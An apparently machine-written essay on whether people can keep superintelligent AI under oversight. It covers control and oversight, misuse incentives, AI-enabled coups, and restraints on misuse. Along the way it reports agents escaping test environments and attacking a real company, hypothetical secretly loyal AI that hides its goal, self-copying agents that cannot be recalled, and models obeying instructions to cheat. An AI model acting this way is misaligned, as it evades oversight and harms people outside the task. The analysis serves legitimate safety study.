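# Whether People Can and Will Keep Superintelligent AI Under Human Oversight

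## What it means for people to oversee a more capable system

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch what an AI system does and judge whether it is acceptable, usually so that someone can step in when it is not. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires such oversight for AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. People have long overseen machines in cockpits, nuclear plants and factories, where the person at the controls usually knows at least as much about the job as is built into the machine. Oversight is harder when the system is better at the job than its overseer, and superintelligence is the extreme case.

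### Superintelligence, oversight and control

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and persuasion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), where, according to a review by Brundage (2015), it means a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. AlphaGo beats the best human players at the board game Go, but nobody worries about controlling it, because it does nothing else. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) describes superintelligence as combining a great deal of autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. The first definition mentions planning and persuasion because a system better at them than its overseers could anticipate their checks or talk them out of using them.

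Many people, and some laws, use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, reviewed the management literature to distinguish them. In their account, control is operational and works before or during an event to prevent a failure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, to detect failures, repair the damage or create incentives to improve. Oversight can prevent harm only when combined with a control, since someone must be able to act on what it detects.

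If a limiter caps a delivery van's speed at 100 kilometres an hour, the owner has control without oversight, because the cap holds even when nobody is watching. Manheim and Homewood give another example of this, a fuel injector, which works too fast for any person to supervise, so engineers fix its limits in advance. If the van instead has only a tracker, whose log the fleet manager reads on Monday, the manager has oversight without control. The manager can learn that the van did 130 on Friday night but can no longer prevent it, although reprimanding the driver may change what happens next Friday.

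Oversight is watching and judging what a system does, with or without the power to step in. Control is the power to direct, limit, correct or stop a system, whether or not anyone is watching it. Some researchers use "oversight" for both. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) include both monitoring and intervening in their definition of oversight, and they warn of arrangements that make a person responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. In the terms defined above, an organisation with such an arrangement has oversight but believes it has control.

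A capability gap, meaning a difference in ability between the system and its overseer on the task in question, makes both control and oversight harder. Control requires somebody to set limits beforehand or judge on the spot what is allowed. Engineers can set limits in advance for a fuel injector because they know the device and every situation it will meet, but nobody can do so for a system that may take on any task. Oversight requires enough understanding to recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood point out that auditing logs for past errors works only if the auditor can tell what happened, and an auditor much less able than the system may not be able to.

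Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think the usual discussion of control starts in the wrong place. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. In their view, power over a machine is at most a means to that. A farmer with a great harvest, they note, still goes hungry if he cannot cook. People could therefore direct an AI perfectly and still not get what they care about, or get it without directing the AI at all. The paper also cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who doubts that control over AI is always good, since control over others often is not.

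These are fair points, but the narrower sense is still the useful one here, because once people can no longer correct a superintelligence, whether they keep getting what they want depends on the system's behaviour rather than their own decisions. Chin and colleagues' observation that control is relative still applies, since one group may have it while another has lost it.

### Five properties of meaningful control

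Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), which argues that people could not in practice control a superintelligence, defines "meaningful human control" by five properties. Suppose a hospital gives the job of buying supplies to an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a computer to carry out a task over many steps by itself.

1. Comprehensibility: the purchasing manager can find out why the agent dropped a supplier of surgical gloves, and can follow the reason.
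2. Goal modification: after a winter of shortages the hospital tells the agent to put a three-month reserve ahead of low prices, and the agent actually drops the old aim.
3. Behavioural boundaries: the agent cannot sign a contract longer than a year, however good the offer.
4. Decision override: the manager cancels one bad order while the rest of the buying goes on.
5. Emergency shutdown: the hospital can stop the agent altogether, at once.

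A hospital could easily have some of these without the others. If it has the switch but its staff can't understand the system, nobody knows when to use the switch. Boundaries also vary in strength. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants any limit on an autonomous system to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Builders of other safety-critical machines publish such figures. A company that has only trained its agent to avoid long contracts, and has seen it avoid them so far, has no such guarantee.

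Shutdown seems the simplest of the five but is harder than it looks. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that kill switches and rollbacks may not work on agents whose actions are irreversible. The hospital can cancel an order for gloves, but it cannot call back patient records that the agent has already sent to a supplier. Shutdown also has to be fast, because even a few hours is a very long time for software. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an agent at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reached the internet from a training environment meant to contain it and ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it.

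### Ability and will

Whether people can keep a superintelligence under oversight depends on what they could do if they made a serious effort. Whether they will is a separate question, about whether those in a position to oversee the system would keep doing so year after year when they stood to gain by stopping.

Suppose people are able to oversee the system, and the hospital's switch for shutting off its purchasing agent works perfectly. After three years, though, the staff who used to do the buying have left, and pressing the switch in the middle of a flu season would mean empty shelves by the weekend. So nobody presses it, even when the agent's orders begin to look odd. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Even if a laboratory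 discovered a perfect method of oversight tomorrow, it would still have to get its competitors to pay for it and accept the delay.

Suppose a hospital's board is determined to check every order an AI agent places and has the budget to do it. That does not help if the agent places orders faster than anyone can read them, or bases them on forecasts that no one on the board can evaluate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that human intervention requires enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond and a workable way to stop the activity. Determination and money can provide some of each, but there may be a capability gap at which no amount of money provides enough. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stresses the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" because people can hold control in name and be unable to exercise it.

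When people lose either the ability or the will to oversee a system, the other also weakens. A reviewer who cannot follow the system's work finds few errors, and an office that finds few errors is an obvious place to save money. Cutting the office then removes the people who might have learned to follow the work. Lasting oversight requires both ability and will, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

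### Four ways control can end

Control over AI can end in four ways, which differ in who makes the decision and why.

- Misuse: someone grants an AI dangerous power for private gain. More broadly, misuse is harm that follows from what a person deliberately has an AI do, or deliberately allows it to do.
- Giving up control: people reduce their own power over AI systems by their own decisions, under pressure or out of convenience. The pressure comes above all from rivals.
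- Handover: people deliberately transfer the highest decisions of a society or institution to AI, because they think the transfer good or unavoidable.
- Loss of control: AI systems act outside human direction when nobody chose to let them, and there is no ready way to restore it.

Misuse, giving up control and handover are mainly failures of will because each begins with somebody's choice, while loss of control is a failure of ability. Mowshowitz sorts the dangers similarly, into deliberate harm by people, unintended harm from AI, and the bad combined effects of competition. Handover is a separate category here because its supporters act in good faith and may be under no pressure. Four cases, three of them imagined, illustrate these categories.

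Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a scenario in which the head of a leading AI project gives only a small circle access to its best systems and uses them to help overthrow the government. At the extreme, a single person commands millions of superintelligent systems. This is misuse, and it is also a case where control is relative in Chin and colleagues' sense, because the leader may keep complete control of the AI while everyone else loses all influence over it.

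A parliament could vote, after a long public debate, to give an AI the final say over the national budget because most members believe it would decide more wisely than they do. No rival would be forcing them, and nobody would profit privately. This would still be a handover of control, whether or not the members were right about the AI.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software when the models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and were apparently after information that would help with the task. OpenAI had asked the models to hack inside the test and had loosened their safeguards for it, but nobody had chosen to attack a real company. Observers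 quoted in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) call the episode the first real-world case of loss of control. It fits the first half of the definition well, because Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. It fits the second half only loosely, because the damage was limited and OpenAI regained control.

The last case involves both giving up control and losing it. A trading firm that is losing money to faster competitors gives up control when it drops the rule that a trader must approve every large order from its AI agent. It loses control when the agent later begins moving money through accounts at other banks in a way that nobody at the firm intended or can stop. The first step is realistic. *Automating supervision of AI delegates* notes that looser supervision already gives a limited speed advantage in high-frequency trading, where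 today's algorithms have a narrow range of predefined actions. An agent with a wider range would have more ways to go wrong without the approval rule. Mowshowitz also connects the two steps, naming competition as a likely motive for risking a loss of control.

### From Turing to Bostrom

In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that people might keep a thinking machine subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw a problem with relying on that. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it and so must stay open to their interference. Checkers programs of the day could already beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training.

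Wiener's central argument was that even a machine no cleverer than people may escape their oversight if it acts faster than they can follow, because their criticism may arrive too late to make a difference. Wiener compared two neurological patients who cannot stand up: one is paralysed, while the other has ataxia, with sound muscles but no sense of where the limbs are. An operator who has a working switch but does not know when to use it is like the patient with ataxia, able to control the machine but not to oversee it. Wiener also doubted that a highly intelligent machine could be fully subservient, using the example of a Roman slaveholder with a cleverer Greek slave: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be quite sure that they have given it the purpose they really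 want.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965 as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, so the first would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often quote the passage without this condition, as organism.earth does on its page of quotations from Good. Good expected the method of control to come from the machine, so people would need its cooperation before they had any means of compelling it. He nevertheless wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

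Bostrom's *Superintelligence* turned these remarks into a field of study. Bostrom treated the "control problem" as a principal–agent problem, the difficulty of relying on somebody who has different aims and better information. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) includes a table of his proposed remedies. Some limit what the system can do, by confining it, making it depend on a reward, running it on inferior hardware, or shutting it down if it becomes too dangerous. Others shape what the system aims at, for example by teaching it to keep its activities within narrow bounds. Researchers now call the second approach alignment, and they call a system misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Control Inversion* rightly distinguishes alignment from control, because a perfectly aligned superintelligence that nobody could stop would be benign but still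 outside human control. Bostrom's remedies deal almost entirely with whether people can keep control, and they assume a developer who already wants to.

As of December 2026, no publicly known system is a superintelligence in the full sense. But the strongest models work as agents, alone or in large teams, often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and have solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations. People set the task and look at the result, but often see little of what happens in between. After agents broke out of tests and reached real systems in the summer of 2026, AI companies moved quickly to tighten containment. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that methods for detecting a loss of control have nevertheless not kept pace with the agents' abilities.

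## Giving AI dangerous power for private gain

Some people may give an AI dangerous power because they expect to gain from it. Dangerous power here means whatever lets a system do serious harm to people who never agreed to the risk, such as access to their computers, command of weapons, a large budget that nobody checks, or freedom to copy itself onto other machines. The argument that somebody will eventually do this has four premises:

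1. Some people will be able to give an AI dangerous power.
2. Some of them would profit by doing so.
3. They bear only part of the risk, or they misjudge it.
4. Nothing stops all of them in time.

The conclusion holds even if most people are decent and careful, because one exception is enough. The AI need not be misaligned either, since obeying an extortionist would make it dangerous. The last premise, that neither self-interest nor law nor the AI's own refusal would stop everyone, is the most disputed. There is already some evidence on the other three, which concern ability, motive and risk.

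### Who could do it

A few thousand dollars is enough to commit ordinary crime with AI agents. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies while a cybersecurity researcher watched for a couple of weeks. According to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), the hacker tried more than 1,200 sites, most of them online stores, so roughly one attempt in twelve succeeded. Reuters could not determine whether the hacker took any data.

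Another case from the autumn of 2026 did more measurable damage. *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records* (Ahmed, 2026) reports findings by the firm Gambit Security. The agents also planted software on retailers' sites to capture customers' payment details.

Criminals ran automated attacks on websites long before AI agents existed, so the number of victims alone does not show how much the agents added. The cases are better evidence of who can use such agents. Neither campaign required the resources of a frontier company or a government, and the agents in Ahmed's report were open-source, so no supplier could cut off the attackers by closing an account.

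For now, few people could give an AI enough power to endanger a country. Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the likeliest to attempt a coup with AI. The group may grow. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) considers AI systems that can plan, understand how power works and beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion. Once some actors can build these systems, Carlsmith expects more and more to become able to, unless somebody actively tries to prevent it. The premise about ability is already true of burglary and fraud, but for catastrophe it depends on whether developers build far stronger systems and how many people get to use them.

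### What they would gain

Carlsmith begins with a good reason to doubt that anyone would knowingly put a dangerous AI to work, which is that unsafe products lose customers. If engineers could not build planes that stay in the air, people would stop flying. Few people would buy a household robot that sometimes killed the cat. Failures also cost companies money. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

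Carlsmith answers that this reasoning rules out only systems with obvious faults. A system may pass every test and earn a lot of money, yet still be dangerous in situations the tests didn't cover. Carlsmith compares this to a laboratory that breeds chimpanzees cleverer than people and rewards them with food and entertainment. The chimpanzees design vaccines and clean-energy technology, but they would also seize power given a good opportunity. Once there is a pandemic to stop or a billion dollars to be made, somebody will want to give them more to do, even if everyone knows there is some danger.

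The attractions Carlsmith lists include profit, prestige, the excitement of discovery, the chance to cure diseases, the wish to keep up with a competitor or get there first, and power for oneself, one's company or one's country. People can gain several of these before any harm occurs. A company may earn money for years from a system that later turns against it, and an executive who sold their shares before then keeps the proceeds.

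Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AI systems that seek power against their makers' wishes. He put the chance that this leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in a note of May 2022. These estimates do not cover misuse. But the same incentives apply to a developer who strongly suspects a danger and goes ahead for the money, deliberately allowing the harm. A thief's motive is even easier to explain, because the thief profits from what the victim loses.

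### Who pays when it goes wrong

An action can be worthwhile for the person who takes it and still be terrible for society as a whole. Economists call the harm to other people an externality. Carlsmith compares risky AI deployment to carbon emissions, where the emitter gets the benefit and the whole world shares the damage.

Suppose an actor gains $10 billion from a step that has a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, $10 billion of which would fall on the actor. The actor's expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $0.1 billion, so it expects to profit by $9.9 billion. The expected loss to everyone, including the actor, is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion. Even after adding the actor's gain, the world is $90 billion worse off on average.

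More generally, let *G* be the gain, *p* the probability of disaster, *D* the total damage and *s* the share of the damage that falls on the actor. An actor who cares only about money takes the step when

*G* > *p* × *s* × *D*,

whereas the step is good for everyone together only when

*G* > *p* × *D*.

In the example, *s* is one thousandth. The step stops being worthwhile for the world once the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%, but it remains profitable on average for the actor at any chance short of certainty, because the actor can lose at most $10 billion, the same amount the step brings in. Better evidence about the danger would therefore not change this actor's mind. Having to bear a larger share of the damage would, but that share would have to be at least a tenth, or $1 trillion, which is more than almost anyone could pay.

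The example assumes that disasters cost only money. If the disaster might kill the actor and the actor's children, $10 billion greatly understates the private loss. Carlsmith grants that this personal risk is an important difference from climate change, where the harm to any one emitter is small and comes late. Someone who believed a step had a real chance of killing everybody would have a strong selfish reason to avoid it.

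Two things weaken that reason. One deployment may add very little to the overall danger, so the actor may conclude, perhaps correctly, that it is almost certainly safe. People have also knowingly risked their lives for power, glory, military victory and scientific discovery. Carlsmith therefore doesn't regard the risk of death as conclusive evidence that nobody would take it. The premise that actors bear only part of the risk is strongest for large but survivable disasters, such as a collapse of the payment system that the actor can wait out abroad. It is weaker for disasters that nobody would escape, where the argument has to rely more on people misjudging the danger.

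### Why the most optimistic actor decides

People can misjudge a danger even when they aren't greedy. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take a step that affects all the others. Even if every member wants only the common good, the group takes the step more often than it should when each acts on their own judgement.

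Suppose twenty laboratories each have a system that might speed up medicine enormously or might do great harm. Each director makes an honest estimate of which is more likely. Nineteen conclude that the risk is too high and keep their systems switched off. The twentieth, who has the most optimistic estimate, goes ahead and so decides the matter for all of them. That estimate is also more likely than the others to be too optimistic. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a parallel from auctions called the "winner's curse", in which the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

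The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will take a dangerous step, whether from greed, honest error or both. If each of 20 independent actors has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that none does is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance that at least one does.

| Number of actors | At least one acts, if each has a 1% chance | At least one acts, if each has a 5% chance |
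|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |

To cut the risk for 20 actors from 64% to 10%, each actor's chance would have to fall from 5% to about 0.5%. That would be hard to achieve across organisations with different owners, laws and ambitions.

The 64% is the chance that at least one actor takes the gamble, and most gambles in the earlier example end well. If each gamble has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that the 20 actors cause one is only about 1%. If the same situation recurred every year for thirty years, the chance of at least one disaster would rise to about 26%. Carlsmith similarly argues that individual decisions may each add little risk, but that these small risks can accumulate over time and across many actors.

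Independence is a strong assumption, because laboratories read the same research, hire from the same universities and watch each other's accidents. If all twenty always reached the same decision, the chance that at least one acted would be 5% rather than 64%, but all twenty would then act at once. Carlsmith expects some correlation, because if a system is easy to make safe, it is easy for everyone to make safe. Even so, some actors will be overconfident, others will care more about profit or power than about harm to society, and some will operate where the usual laws and market pressures don't apply.

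*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* disputes the common view that the unilateralist's curse affects any group of agents. An experienced bidder who knows about the winner's curse bids less, and a laboratory director who knows that nineteen colleagues have held back can treat that as evidence against going ahead and hold back too. This is a good reply when the actors are thoughtful and can see what the others have decided, but it is less reassuring about people who work in secret or see other people's caution as a business opportunity.

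*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and objects that people invoke the idea especially when they want to stop somebody else from acting. The objection has some merit, since a whistleblower who defies a mistaken consensus is also a unilateralist. But a whistleblower's mistake usually does limited harm. It makes most sense to give the nineteen refusals some weight when someone is considering giving dangerous power to a system that may be impossible to recall, because the harm from that mistake can be unlimited.

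Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such situations. The principle is for people of good will. An actor who stands to gain $10 billion may estimate the danger accurately and go ahead anyway, so a warning against optimism would not stop them.

### Cheating through a machine

Many people pass up easy dishonest money because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether people show the same restraint when a machine does the cheating.

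Participants did a standard task from research on honesty. They rolled a die in private ten times and reported the results, earning one US cent for each reported 1, two cents for each 2, and so on up to six cents. Nobody could check an individual roll. Ten honest reports earn 35 cents on average and ten reported sixes earn 60, so the most a participant can expect to gain by lying is about 25 cents.

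In the first experiment, 597 participants were each assigned one of four ways to report. Some reported for themselves. The others had to let a machine report for them and instructed it by writing explicit rules, choosing example data to train it on, or setting a goal on a dial.

| Way of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Without a machine | Reported each roll | About 95% |
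| Explicit rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Chose among three sets of data: honest, partly dishonest, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 participants, let people in the machine groups report for themselves instead. Those who used the machine were about as honest as in the first experiment, and they again cheated more when they did not have to spell the cheating out. Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer methods to attract more people to the machine, but about half chose it whichever method was offered, so participants did not flock to it in order to cheat.

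In a third experiment, 390 participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language, for a human assistant and for an AI. About a quarter asked for some cheating, and they did not ask the AI for significantly more of it than the human. But the AIs were much more likely to comply. When told to cheat fully, three of the four AI models did so 98% of the time and the fourth 79%, while many of the human assistants reported honestly even though they lost money by refusing.

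Köbis and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants earned money and had to declare it. A 35% tax went to the Red Cross, so underreporting now took money from a charity. Participants intended the AI to declare about 83% of their income and the human assistant about 85%, a small but statistically reliable difference. The models complied with roughly 60% of the instructions to cheat fully, fewer than in the die task. The human assistants complied with only about 25% to 40% of such instructions across the two tasks. Warnings in the models' instructions reduced the cheating. The most effective warning explicitly banned misreporting in that specific task and came right after the user's words, but it is hard to write such a ban for every task in advance.

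People who hold dangerous power will rarely give an agent an explicit order to break the law. They will more often give it a goal, such as winning the contract or raising the share price, and let it choose the means. This resembles the dial condition, in which only about 15% of participants stayed honest. An organisation also loses a safeguard when machines that mostly comply replace subordinates who might refuse.

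The die task cannot show how often people would risk a catastrophe. A quarter of a dollar is far less tempting than $10 billion, and nobody in the experiment faced prison, ruin or death. Raising the stakes makes the prize more attractive and the consequences more frightening, and the experiments don't show which effect is stronger. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which cheating on the task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. This is useful support, but these are small offences too. The models were also several generations old by the end of 2026, so their exact rates of compliance are mostly of historical interest.

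The experiments also don't quite match the argument, because they measure what is common among ordinary participants, while the argument is about what a rare person with unusual power would do. The roughly 5% who cheated even without a machine may be as relevant as the 85% who cheated with the dial.

### Seizing a state

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), describes how AI could help a small group take political power for itself. It starts from the premise that nobody has ever ruled alone. Dictators need soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will turn up, and any of these people can refuse.

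Refusal is powerful partly because people watch each other. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) draws on research finding that a coup's success depends on what members of the armed forces expect one another to do. A colonel who thinks the other regiments will stay loyal to the government will see joining the plotters as suicidal. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country because the plotters persuaded everyone else not to intervene.

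First, AI could change this by replacing the people who might refuse. A head of state could order military robots and drones that obey the leader rather than the law, and AI systems in the civil service could take over surveillance, censorship and the harassment of opponents. A general strike would lose much of its force if AI did the strikers' work. Davidson and colleagues concede that armies will probably be careful about handing weapons to autonomous systems, but a tense rivalry with another country might hurry them.

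The second danger is secret loyalty. A secretly loyal AI would appear to serve its owner and the law while working for somebody else. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of the research staff with AI systems that answer only to the head. The head tells them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and no other human ever has to know. Those models help design the generation after that and pass the loyalty on, until an army buys equipment that runs on a later model that has inherited it.

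Researchers have shown that an AI system can hide a goal until it gets a chance to act on it, which is the most solid evidence for this part of the scenario. But the full scenario also requires the hidden loyalty to survive repeated retraining and go undetected in the tests an army would run before trusting a system with weapons. Davidson and colleagues think it could, if the company's technology is far ahead of the testers'.

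Exclusive access is the third danger, because the few who have it can use the best systems for strategy, propaganda, weapons design or breaking into other people's machines. Large undertakings used to require large numbers of people. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone organising that many people has to convince them that the work is at least acceptable, and those who disagree can talk to a journalist. Someone with an AI workforce doesn't have to persuade staff or trust them to keep quiet.

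Davidson and colleagues illustrate all three dangers with the fictional story of Nathan Reeves, whom the US government appoints to run its central AI project. Reeves gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems and begins to fear that the Pentagon will misuse the technology. He follows an AI adviser's suggestion to make all later systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president escalates a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House. He does not begin as a villain, and he acts as much from misjudging his own fitness to rule as from ambition.

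The scenario has several weak points, some of which 80,000 Hours itself lists. AI may turn out to be less useful for persuasion or research than the scenario assumes. Several companies may stay close enough that none gets a decisive lead. Voters, journalists, courts and rival politicians already hold power and will fight to keep it, and mature democracies almost never suffer coups. Plotters who suspect that an AI is misaligned also have a selfish reason not to rely on it for a coup.

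*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* questions whether a coup is the right thing to worry about. It treats gradual consolidation, in which those already in office gather more power, as probably more plausible. That is a fair correction to the emphasis on robots around the White House, but it is not reassuring, because a slow accumulation of contracts, databases and emergency powers may never give anyone a particular day on which they know they have to choose, as a coup gives officers.

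Concentrated power need not end in catastrophe either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that a complete account has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. On the second point, Davidson and colleagues argue that strikes and disobedience lose their force. They say less in this scenario about what a ruler like Reeves would do once his power was secure. But for the question of oversight, the scenario is already bad enough once the public can no longer remove him.

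The three dangers may also not occur together. A leader with only exclusive access still has to deal with human soldiers, and secretly loyal software is of limited use in an army that keeps people at the controls. The scenario is most plausible in a country that has centralised AI development under one person and automated much of its army. No country had done both by the end of 2026.

### When the user cannot govern the AI

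Misuse turns into loss of control when the person who gave an AI its power can no longer direct it or call it back. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that its laboratory catches trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts down with one that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. The second AI could keep spreading and become harder to contain, like an engineered virus that escapes from a laboratory and unlike a plane crash, whose direct harm soon ends.

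An extortionist might let an AI agent copy itself so that no single raid can end the business. That is the extortionist's choice, and whatever the agent then does on instruction is misuse. Suppose the police arrest the extortionist a few months later, and the extortionist is willing to end the operation. Some copies are on machines that nobody has listed, and they would continue to pursue the same aim. No person would be directing them, and the extortionist would be as unable to stop them as the victims are.

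People who misuse AI are badly placed to prevent this. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI had engineers who could investigate, and it could cooperate openly with the victim. A criminal cannot hire an outside auditor or ask the developer for help, and has often chosen an agent because it has few restrictions. Criminals also work in secret to avoid the police, which leaves few people who might notice that the agent has gone wrong.

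A coup leader faces the same problem on a larger scale. In the discussion under Forethought's summary, one reader asked whether a human takeover could be the best available outcome if it were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and ended the race that makes an AI takeover likely. The reply was that a coup makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to take over. Most people oppose the leader's plan, so the leader cannot use them to monitor the AI and has to trust the AI to seize power and then hand that power over.

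If the AI does hand power to the leader, that is some evidence that the AI was not misaligned, in which case an AI takeover was unlikely anyway. The evidence is weaker than it looks, as another comment in the same discussion pointed out, because a misaligned AI might find it convenient to keep the leader in office for a while, perhaps because foreign governments prefer to deal with a human. The AI would keep carrying out the leader's orders, and the leader would have no way to tell this from being in charge.

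## Whether self-interest, law or the AI itself would prevent such misuse

Anyone who gives an AI power they cannot take back endangers themselves along with everybody else, and most people avoid such danger without being told to. Customers, courts and cautious engineers also discourage it, and the AI itself might refuse. The argument that somebody will eventually misuse a dangerous AI holds only if all of these restraints fail together in at least one case.

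### Fear of one's own machine

Katja Grace makes a good argument from self-interest in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which looks for gaps in the standard argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity. The standard argument usually assumes systems that pursue a goal as far as it will go. Grace reasons that if such systems are hard to use without great destruction, they will also cause their users smaller problems long before any catastrophe. A shopkeeper whose sales agent keeps insulting suppliers to get a discount will go back to a less clever agent. Employers, too, often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. Criminals have the same reason to avoid such systems, since even a thief wants a tool that steals on request and does nothing else.

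Grace concedes that users would still choose more autonomous systems than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on other people. Grace doesn't mention that fear of one's own AI deters people only from using systems they can't control. An AI that does exactly what an extortionist asks is no threat to the extortionist, so every advance in making AI obedient removes some of the fear that might have deterred misuse.

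Some people also have little to lose. Suppose a dictator is losing a civil war and has a 50% chance of dying within a year. Letting an AI system run the war would cut the chance of a fatal defeat to 20%, but the engineers warn of a 10% chance that the system would turn on whoever commands it. A dictator who uses it survives only if neither happens, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, compared with 50% without it. Even a dictator who believes the warning and wants only to stay alive could therefore choose to use the system.

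The behavior of AI developers is evidence of how far fear restrains people, though it is hard to interpret. The researcher Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from the AI company Anthropic in 2026 that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and are racing ahead anyway. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Philip Ball is skeptical of such warnings in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). He thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of geniuses whose inventions are too powerful for ordinary people to understand, and now seems to believe it.

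AI developers' fear of what they are building is probably sincere rather than a sales pitch, even though it stops none of them. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. But a developer may think that somebody more careless would build the same system if they stopped, in which case it is in their interest to continue. Developers will hold back out of fear only if they expect that to make them safer, and in a field with many competitors, very few may expect it.

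### What customers punish

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect businesses to reject AI that nobody can control. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that a system also needs power to be dangerous, and they would rather limit that power. Researchers who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so they concentrate on its goals instead.

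They give two reasons to expect companies to do this. Faulty products lose customers, as Carlsmith also noted, and a system has to do well in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it ignores the traffic laws, its owner will shut it down and have it redesigned, and no one will trust it with a power station.

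People can also limit a system's power without being as capable as the system. In a nuclear plant, automated tools with narrow tasks handle what happens too fast for people, while the operators keep control of the whole plant. A hospital could limit an AI purchasing agent without understanding the market for surgical gloves as well as the agent does. The hospital could give the agent access to suppliers' catalogues but not to patient records, halt all buying automatically once a day's spending passed a fixed limit, and keep every order cancellable for 24 hours.

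These limits are less useful if the agent can talk the staff into lifting them. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, disputes both predictions. But even a very persuasive agent would find it fairly hard to get around a spending limit that nobody on the ward has the authority to raise.

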